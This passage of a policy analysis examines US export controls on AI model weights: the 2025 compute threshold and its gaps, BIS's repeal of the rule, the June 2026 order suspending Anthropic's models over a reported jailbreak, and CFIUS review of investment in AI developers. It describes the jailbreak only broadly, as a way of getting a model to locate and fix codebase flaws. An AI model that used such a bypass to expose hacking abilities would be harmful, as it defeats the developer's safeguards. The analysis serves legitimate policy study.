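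A cloud firm would be unlikely to overlook such an order. If an H100 chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for more than nine months. But a customer could do the first half of the training with one firm and the second half with another, so that each firm saw an order below the threshold and only the customer knew the total.

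### The threshold in numbers

At six operations per active parameter, a model with 300 billion of them needs 1.8 × 10¹² operations for each training token. If its developer trains it on 50 trillion tokens, the total is:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

That is below the threshold, and the developer could send the weights abroad without a licence under this entry. With 60 trillion tokens, the total is:

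6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹³) = 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations

The weights are now covered, because the threshold is about 55.6 trillion training tokens. A developer that had planned to train on 60 trillion tokens could stop at 55 trillion, probably lose very little of the model's ability, and export the weights freely.

The entry counted all training operations, including later fine-tuning, and excluded only data collection and preparation. The 50-trillion-token model would therefore cross the threshold if its developer trained it on 5.6 trillion more tokens. It would also cross if a foreign customer received the weights legally and did the extra training on chips subject to the EAR. The customer could keep using the resulting model, but would have to satisfy the US rules before passing it on. If later training had not counted, a developer could have stopped just short of 10²⁶ operations, exported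 the weights and finished training abroad.

BIS was more generous to developers who started from a published model. They could train it further with up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25% of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher, and the result would stay outside the entry. BIS described this as a relatively small amount of additional training, and it is small next to 10²⁶. But for a model like Kimi K3, with about 104 billion active parameters, 2 × 10²⁵ operations are enough to train on about 32 trillion tokens, which is as much data as many developers would use to train a model from scratch. A company could therefore turn a public model into a considerably better private one and still export it freely.

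A separate limit applied to data centres that wanted advance approval from BIS to receive large numbers of chips. Without further permission, their operators could not train a covered model outside the favoured countries, or rent out chips for that purpose to companies from elsewhere. They could fine-tune a covered model using up to 25% of the operations of the original training. For the 60-trillion-token model, that allowed 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, or another 15 trillion tokens.

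### A threshold that was meant to rise

BIS accepted that a fixed threshold for training operations would soon cover unexceptional models. People have little reason to steal a closed model when they can download a better one for free. The entry therefore exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on a set of widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. Developers could decide for themselves whether a model was exempt, with the help of BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS for a ruling.

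The exemption's wording does not quite achieve its purpose, because it compares models by training operations instead of ability. Suppose an efficient laboratory publishes a strong model that took only 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A closed model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ and scores lower is not worth protecting, yet it still needs a licence, because its training took more operations than are needed to match the published model. Whenever the best published model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the exemption has no effect, because models below that threshold need no licence anyway.

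The rule could also have let strong models through. If ordinary methods take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match the best published model, a developer with better methods might use 2 × 10²⁶ to produce something well ahead of it. Read literally, the rule would have exempted that developer's weights because it used fewer operations than the number needed. Much would have depended on whose methods BIS assumed when it calculated the number "needed", and BIS would have had to settle that when a company first asked for a ruling.

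### What a count of operations misses

BIS called the number of operations used to train a model a reasonable proxy for its performance. A developer budgets these operations before training begins, so it knows by then whether it will need a licence. The number comes from engineering records, so it does not depend on the choice of test questions, and a developer cannot lower it by having the model answer badly on purpose. A test for dangerous abilities would be closer to what officials worry about, but it would come later and be easier to dispute.

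BIS said the proxy holds "given a fixed model architecture", but developers continually change their architectures and training methods. If improvements halved the operations needed for a given level of ability each year, matching the ability of a model that took 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take 5.4 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.7 × 10²⁵ the year after that. The control, unchanged, would stop covering that level of ability within a year. BIS was aware of such gains, and attributed the lead of closed models over published ones partly to private algorithmic advances that got more out of the same computing power.

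When its weights came out, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the best closed models on general ability, but it probably fell below the line of 10²⁶ training operations that BIS drew in January 2025 to mark the next generation of dangerous models. If so, a closed model of the same design would have needed no licence. Kimi K3 would have reached 10²⁶ operations only after training on some 160 trillion tokens, and leading models usually train on tens of trillions. The formula behind this estimate leaves out part of the later training, so the true total could be higher.

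Distilled models are an even clearer case. If a developer trains a student model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens of answers from the 300-billion-parameter model above (the teacher), the training takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 3% of the threshold. The entry left out data collection, and it is unclear whether producing the answers should count as that or as training. Producing them takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, at about two per active parameter for each token, so even if both steps count, the total is only 12% of the threshold. The student will not match its teacher on every task, but it may come close on those the developer chose for it, such as hacking.

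A licence threshold based on training computation also ignores the computation a holder spends running the model. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 300 billion active parameters uses about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations to give a direct answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first works through the problem for 100,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as many. Models often solve problems this way that they fail when they answer at once, and a holder with enough chips can also run many attempts and keep the best. The model trained on 50 trillion tokens might therefore do more for a well-equipped state than the one trained on 60 trillion does for an ordinary user, but only the 60-trillion-token model needed a licence.

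The count can still serve as a first filter because it picks out very expensive models, which at any given time include most of the strongest. Officials could instead use it only to choose which models to examine, and base the licence decision on what the model can do. BIS wrote that it would consider better measures as they became available.

### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS based much of its case on the argument that if a terrorist organisation obtained an advanced model's weights even once, it could have the model's full abilities permanently, and nobody could easily stop further copies from spreading. The agency therefore adopted a presumption of denial to make sure that officials looked hard at every application. It feared that holders would strip out a model's safeguards and use it for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance.

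An exported copy of a model's weights can be kept permanently, but it matters less once an equally good model is free to download. BIS partly conceded this when it explained that it had left smaller models uncontrolled because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so a control would have been ineffective. The same reasoning will apply to each generation of models in turn.

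BIS's other argument is stronger. The agency wanted the weights of the most capable models to spread in stages, so that governments and developers would have time to understand each generation and prepare defences. Even a delay of a few months helps with that, and the rule also limited sales of the chips needed to train a substitute.

Industry and American partners and allies protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster, and the docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) contains 67 public comments. After the change of administration, BIS itself criticised the rule. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes its statement that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation".

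The criticism that the rule was too complex is fair even for the few pages on weights. Before sending one file abroad, a developer had to know how many operations had gone into the model in total, whether it was derived from a published model, how many operations it would take to match the best published model, who ultimately owned the recipient, and whether the recipient's data centre met the conditions. Allied governments also had reason to complain, because many of them were missing from the list and the rule applied broadly to transactions between their own companies.

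The effect on innovation is harder to see in this part of the rule. An American developer could still train what it liked, sell access worldwide, publish its weights, and host its models on its own secure servers in most countries. It lost the freedom to give copies of a closed model to companies outside the favoured group, but developers rarely do that. The limits on chip sales affected much larger sums and probably accounted for most of the opposition.

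### From non-enforcement to repeal

BIS stopped enforcing the rule before formally repealing it. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. In the announcement of 13 May 2025, BIS also promised a formal repeal and a much simpler replacement.

Neither came quickly, and the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US rules in force. It was still binding on exporters, although the government had told them in a press release to ignore it. The law firm Miller & Chevalier still described the situation this way in mid-2026. This mattered because the duty of some foreign investors to notify CFIUS depends on what the control list contains.

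In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit office, the GAO, whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and lets Congress overturn them. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) answered on 12 May 2026, a year after the announcement. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, the planned repeal was not yet a final decision that Congress could review, but the instruction not to enforce the rule did fall under the Act. BIS had not submitted that instruction to Congress.

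By then BIS had already attempted a replacement. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. The government's published agenda had described the project as repealing parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and creating a more streamlined framework for deploying American AI securely abroad.

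The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in its rule on remote access to chips. It noted there that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster confirms that the repeal removed ECCN 4E091, along with several licence exceptions. Without that entry, the foreign direct product rule for weights and red flag 28 no longer apply to anything. Two provisions of the 2025 text survived, both about chips: an exception for companies that manufacture or store them, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

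BIS did not replace the entry with another control on weights. Neither its own summary of the new rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes includes one. BIS did replace the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to send them to the countries that BIS already restricted before 2025 and to five more where it sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to American companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

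The Brazilian bank's server supplier needs a licence for the chips because BIS fears that they might end up in China. The model's developer doesn't need a licence based on the control list to send the bank the weights, although a file is much easier to pass on than a rack of servers.

### What there is to learn from an unenforced rule

The rule left no record of applications, refusals or penalties, so there is no way to tell how often BIS would have granted licences despite its presumption of denial, whether companies would have counted their operations honestly, or how many customers would have turned to Chinese models. The gap between American and Chinese models during 2025 and 2026 is not evidence for or against the control, which never operated in practice. Developers may have changed some plans between January and May 2025 because they expected to have to comply, but any effect was probably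 small and would be hard to trace.

The drafting is better evidence. It shows that officials can define weights as a controlled item, separate possession from access, and exempt most trade among allies, all within the existing export regulations. Defining the item was simple, but using a numerical threshold to track the frontier caused difficulties, as did a country list too coarse to distinguish a bank from an adversary. Another agency could fix some of these faults with better drafting. The threshold would still need regular revision, which would be hard for a process that took eighteen months to repeal a rule its own agency had disowned.

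The repeal is limited evidence of how BIS viewed controls on weights, because the package it dropped consisted mainly of chip controls and its published criticisms were about bureaucracy and innovation in general. BIS did not argue that foreign possession of leading models was harmless. Thirteen months after it stopped enforcing the general rule, the Commerce Department used its export powers against two of Anthropic's models, through an order addressed only to that company.

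## The June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models, and whether access is an export

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5 to the public. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* describes Fable 5 as the first Mythos-class model that ordinary customers could use. Anthropic had withheld the earlier Mythos from them because of its hacking capabilities, and it gave Fable 5 safeguards meant to block such use. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use either model, and within hours Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. The department had applied export law to the use of a model, which the 2025 rule had not restricted, rather than to the transfer of its weights.

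### From release to shutdown and back

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. According to Reddie, the information came from an Amazon researcher, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it to the government. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

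The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It was an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports, with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it issued a broader public rule. The letter to Anthropic, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, covered every foreign national in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

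Reuters saw a copy of the order, and Dawn published its account as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. The order did not apply to Americans, but they lost access too because Anthropic had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality.

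*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, presented it in public. Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

Anthropic disputed this the same evening. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.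 Anthropic also wrote that thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the US and British governments, had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses. It argued that no developer can yet rule out narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

The two sides could easily disagree about the same demonstration, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and finding flaws is also a large part of an attacker's work. How much the jailbreak mattered depends on the severity of the flaws it could expose, and the government released no test results with its order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June. They are better placed than most to judge, but people in their field had also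 just lost a useful tool.

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the letter, which said Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed restricted. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials were worried about who used the models, because they could vet a short list of partners but not the general public.

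The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them before others exploit them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

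Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. These terms resemble the conditions on a licence, but they also cover models that did not yet exist. They contain little about the original jailbreak, and Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed it.

### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. The section allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

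Section 4817 also sets out a process in which several departments identify such technologies and the public can comment. On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process before treating the two models as an emerging technology and, if not, what authority he had to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

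Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered them at a House hearing in July. He testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said they do not have to formally approve is-informed letters. He also denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said the risk assessment was a job for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. He may well be right about letters in general, but that doesn't answer the House members' question, which was about identifying an emerging technology under section 4817.

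The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. It applies to any item subject to the EAR, so BIS could use it for a model that no entry on the control list described. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on this ground unprecedented.

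Some of that breadth is defensible. Chinese companies have used resellers and proxies to reach American models for distillation, and an intelligence service could do the same, so a control limited to customers in China would be easy to evade. But such a service could also use an American front company, since the order did not restrict American customers. The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees was harder to justify. Rozenshtein pointed out that restricting them might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and Lutnick exempted the employees two weeks later.

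Both provisions apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers of something that export law covers. Neither makes using a model an export, so the order's legality depends on whether using a model already counted as one.

### Whether using a model is an export

When a programmer in Toronto sends Fable 5 faulty code and receives a corrected version, the weights stay on a server in the United States. In advisory opinions on ordinary software from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS consistently took the view, according to Mayer Brown, that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code passes to the user. Companies rely widely on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website when it restricted Fable. The opinions predate today's language models, and BIS can change its position, but the June letter appears to assume, without giving reasons, that remote use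 can be an export.

The department could try to apply the deemed export rule to foreigners inside the United States, but that rule covers only the release of technology or source code, so the case would depend on what "release" means. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. BIS added that potential access is not a release either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A user of Fable 5 never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. By this reasoning, a Canadian programmer in Boston who gets an answer from the model has received a service. The deemed export rule does not cover the programmer in Toronto, so the department would have to show that Anthropic had sent the model abroad.

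Distillation is the department's best reply because it shows that a model's answers carry some of its ability. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, an answer should not count as a release of the model just because distillation is possible. The analogy is not exact, because distillation is already widespread. But even a court that accepted the distillation argument might apply it only to customers who send huge numbers of requests, and not to the programmer in Toronto, who sent one.

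Rozenshtein raises another possibility, that the model's answers are the controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and those items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack for a foreign customer, the answer might qualify, and the customer would certainly have received it. This theory fits the government's fear better than the others, but it covers far less than the order did, because most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than any class of answers, and it did not identify the controlled items that those answers might help someone build. Blocking every answer to stop the dangerous ones is reasonable only if the safeguards do not work, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they worked.

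The law is much clearer about the weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself". If Anthropic sent them to Toronto, or gave a Canadian employee in its own office access to them, that would probably count as an export. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for the few foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

Sanctions law might have served the government no better. It can reach services as well as goods, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Treasury's powers here rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not allow controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably count as such materials.

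The critics have the better argument about ordinary use of a model. The department would have had to persuade a court to set aside three opinions from its own agency and to accept a country-specific provision as the basis for a worldwide ban. It would have had a far easier case about a transfer of weights.

### Congress and the courts

A bill before Congress would give BIS the power to control remote access, which in the government's view it already had. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that under the bill BIS could license remote access to controlled items as it licenses exports, and penalise breaches. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item through a network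 connection, including a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says the government would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

Supporters of the bill talk mostly about rented chips, but its definition is broad enough that a model might also count as an item. The Senate's version, which Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced in December 2025, is narrower and covers "cloud infrastructure services". In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS argues that this term is defined too narrowly even for rented computing power. The Senate's version would probably not cover a service like Fable 5.

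After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The advocacy group FDD Action was still endorsing it on 25 June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and there is no sign that the Senate has acted since.

Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority to control remote access. That inference is fair but not strong, because legislators also pass laws to remove doubt. In Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the sponsors claim only that current law does not "explicitly" address remote access. BIS's November rule on rented chips is better evidence. It requires a licence for the sale of the chips to the data centre, but BIS could have regulated the renting directly if it had been confident that remote use was already an export.

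A court nearly had to decide whether access to a model is an export. Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). The company had developers in Canada and claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Its complaint argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

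Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on the issues it raised. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Another order could easily escape review in the same way, because a letter takes effect in an evening and a lawsuit usually takes months. A department that lifts its order within three weeks will seldom have to defend it in court. The developer is the obvious plaintiff, but it will need the same officials' goodwill when it releases its next model.

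### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. Just Security noted that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing by executive order without statutory authority, and that the order invoked none.

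OpenAI soon faced a milder version of Anthropic's problem. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it limited the release to a small group of partners, after telling the government which partners were taking part. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

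The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and kept it secret. Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) on 13 October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. He calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration, so the two pieces are one person's opinion. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of politics, had already described the executive order as an involuntary preapproval system in practice.

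Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that presidents may need the power to restrict dangerous models temporarily. He objects to a president using that power in secret and without rules, because the president could then hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require that they be disclosed and reviewed by the courts.

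"Licensing" is a slight exaggeration, because a developer can still legally release a model without asking, but Kessler's testimony supports the label. He told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the executive order. OpenAI agreed to a limited release two weeks after seeing the department use those tools.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If that is right, the approval lasted three days. Such an approval gives developers less than a licence would, because although BIS can revoke a licence too, its holder knows the terms on which it was granted.

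### A letter compared with a published rule

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read it | Anyone | Anthropic, until the press obtained it | Anyone |
| What it covered | Closed weights above a stated number of training operations, and chips | Two named models | Chips for data centres that supply a stated amount of computing power to certain foreign companies |
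| Time to comply | Four months | None | 90 days for data centres already supplying such companies |
| How it ended | BIS never enforced it and repealed it after 22 months | Lutnick lifted it after 18 days | Still in force |

The letter's great advantage is speed. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, a rule with a four-month waiting period would have been useless against it. But a published rule can be faster than that. The November measure was an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. For models, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items, to publish technical criteria that apply to every developer.

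Acting quickly helped in June because access to a model can be withdrawn after it is granted. Anthropic closed the service, negotiated and reopened it. If it had licensed a copy of the weights to a company in Toronto on 9 June, a letter on 12 June would have come too late. A letter can prevent a transfer of weights only if officials learn of the deal before the developer sends the file. Since the repeal of ECCN 4E091, no entry on the control list prompts a developer to tell them.

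The June order's breadth would be less of a problem for weights. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and the company had no practical way to separate out the foreigners overnight. A licence for weights has a named recipient, so BIS could write to the developer about that recipient alone, as it has long done with chips, without interrupting anyone else's service.

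In either case, the rules become less predictable. The House members asked Lutnick whether models with similar abilities, including open-weight ones, would face the same test. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to apply it to them. This fed suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that this dispute caused the order, and Kessler insists that the order rested on an assessment of risk. But Anthropic cannot rule out the suspicion when the standard is secret and applied only to it. Under the 2025 threshold, though it was crude, every developer's operations would have counted the same.

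Foreign customers have a similar difficulty, since they cannot estimate how often they will lose a service without knowing what would cause the loss. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks this is the wrong reading, because the order may have reflected a real security concern and was not aimed at allies. A buyer might agree with him and still want a second supplier. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, recalls that strict American controls on night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop substitutes. He thinks controls that are too loose are also dangerous, and he sees no clear solution.

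At the July hearing, members of both parties raised the question of whether to use letters or rules. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. S&P Global reported that BIS had added no names to its public blacklist of foreign companies since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, which gives his complaint some support. When Keith Self, a Republican, asked about the agency's policies, Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

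BIS could use the two tools together, with a published rule to specify which transfers of weights developers must report in advance and a letter to freeze a suspicious transfer for a few weeks while officials investigate. Letters about chips have often led to public rules, but five months after the order on Fable and Mythos, BIS had still not published one for models.

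## US screening of investment into and out of AI companies

A foreign company that cannot get a copy of an American developer's weights may try to buy the developer, or a stake in it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, can review such deals. Its powers over small stakes depend partly on the export control list, which no longer includes weights.

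### Which deals CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business, whatever the business does. A small shareholding can be enough for control. In one example from the current regulations (eCFR), a fund gains control of a company by buying a 7% voting interest along with the right to terminate its significant contracts. An investor with the same right over an AI developer's licensing and hosting contracts would have a large say in who holds the weights.

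The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) added some stakes that fall short of control. They must be in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. Under the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), such a stake is reviewable at any size if it gives the investor one of these:

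- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings
- access to important technical information that is not public
- involvement in major decisions about the technology, such as who may license it or how the company protects it.

An unpublished training method would count as technical information, and the weights probably would too. CFIUS cannot review a purely passive stake of 10% or less that carries none of these rights. It also cannot review most small stakes held by investors from a few close allies.

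Filing is usually voluntary. CFIUS's annual report on 2025 describes two ways to file: a short declaration, which gets an answer within 30 days, and a full notice, which leads to a review of up to 45 days and, if needed, an investigation of up to 45 more. Companies file because CFIUS normally can't reopen a deal it has cleared. It can also review a deal that nobody filed, including one that closed years ago.

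### Conditions and prohibition

If CFIUS finds a risk, it can negotiate or impose conditions. According to *CFIUS at 50* (2026), the law firm Kirkland & Ellis' guide to the annual report, these now include proxy agreements, under which people acceptable to CFIUS exercise the foreign owner's voting rights. Other conditions bar certain staff from certain posts or require approval before foreign nationals visit. CFIUS could let an AI developer's foreign owner collect the profits but require the weights to stay on American servers that the owner's staff cannot access.

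The repeal of ECCN 4E091, the control list's entry for closed weights, makes such conditions more important. While the entry was formally in force, a foreign parent would still have needed an export licence to receive a copy of its new subsidiary's weights, unless an exception applied. CFIUS can clear a deal without conditions if other laws adequately address the risk, but with the entry gone, it has to restrict the transfer of weights itself.

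Conditions on model weights would be hard to enforce. In 2025, CFIUS monitored 234 agreements and made 40 site visits, or about one for every six agreements. It had made 79 visits the year before, and Kirkland & Ellis attributes the decline mainly to gaps in government funding. Even 79 visits would do little to catch an employee who copies a file in half an hour, so enforcement would have to rely mostly on technical barriers and logs.

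Only the president can prohibit a deal, normally within 15 days of the end of the investigation. The order can come too late to stop a buyer from copying model weights. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, an American firm, in 2020, and President Trump ordered it to sell in 2025. Suirui did not comply, and the Justice Department is suing to enforce the order. If Jupiter had been an AI developer, Suirui would have had five years to copy its weights, and a forced sale would not undo that. CFIUS therefore needs to know about such deals before they close, and only mandatory filing guarantees that it will.

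### How the control list decides who must file

The legal definition of critical technology is mostly drawn from other lists. It includes arms on the munitions list, items that BIS controls for certain reasons, and emerging and foundational technologies controlled under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act. In September 2020 the Treasury Department tied the filing duty to export licensing. If a developer would need a licence to export its critical technology to the investor, the parties must file at least 30 days before a reviewable deal closes.

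Before January 2025, model weights were not on the export control list, so holding them did not make a developer a critical technology business. BIS then added an entry for some weights, ECCN 4E091, for reasons of regional stability, one of the grounds that make a technology critical under CFIUS rules. An American developer of a covered closed model therefore became a critical technology business. Because the entry required a licence for every destination, nearly every foreign investor who wanted board rights in such a developer would have had to file with CFIUS.

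The requirement to file with CFIUS also covered investors from countries the 2025 rule favoured. The filing test disregards all but a few licence exceptions, and the new exception for close allies was among those it disregarded. As the rules were written, a German fund could have received the weights without a licence, but would have had to notify CFIUS before sending an observer to the board.

The CFIUS test depends on what export law requires, even if BIS chooses not to enforce it, so a cautious investor had reason to file until the repeal. A less cautious investor could have argued that the requirement no longer applied once BIS had disavowed it. CFIUS keeps filings confidential, so outsiders can't tell which view investors took.

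Since the repeal, model weights no longer make a developer a critical technology business, but many developers still qualify on other grounds. They may write encryption software, design their own chips or build systems for the military. Encryption qualifies many software companies, but their investors seldom have to file on that basis, because the export licence exception that usually covers encryption is one of the few that remove the filing requirement.

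In his first letter to Anthropic, dated 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied partly on section 1758(b)(1), which is section 4817(b)(1) in the US Code. This arguably made Mythos 5 and Fable 5 critical technologies in their own right. His other legal ground, the risk of diversion to military intelligence, would not have done so, because it restricts users and destinations without classifying the item. House members raised the concern that the government may have skipped the section's process for identifying such technologies, and Anthropic could have disputed the models' status on that ground.

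A foreign investor would still have needed a licence after the second letter, so Anthropic's status did not change until Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June.

The letters probably made little difference. Small-stake deals that were already binding when a section 1758 control began are exempt from this ground for review, so the letters could have affected only those signed during the 18 days. If the two models took more than 10²⁶ training operations, as seems likely, the unrepealed entry already covered them. The same letter would matter more today, because it could turn a developer into a critical technology business in the middle of a funding round, and investors would have no published list to check.

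### A 3% stake with a board observer

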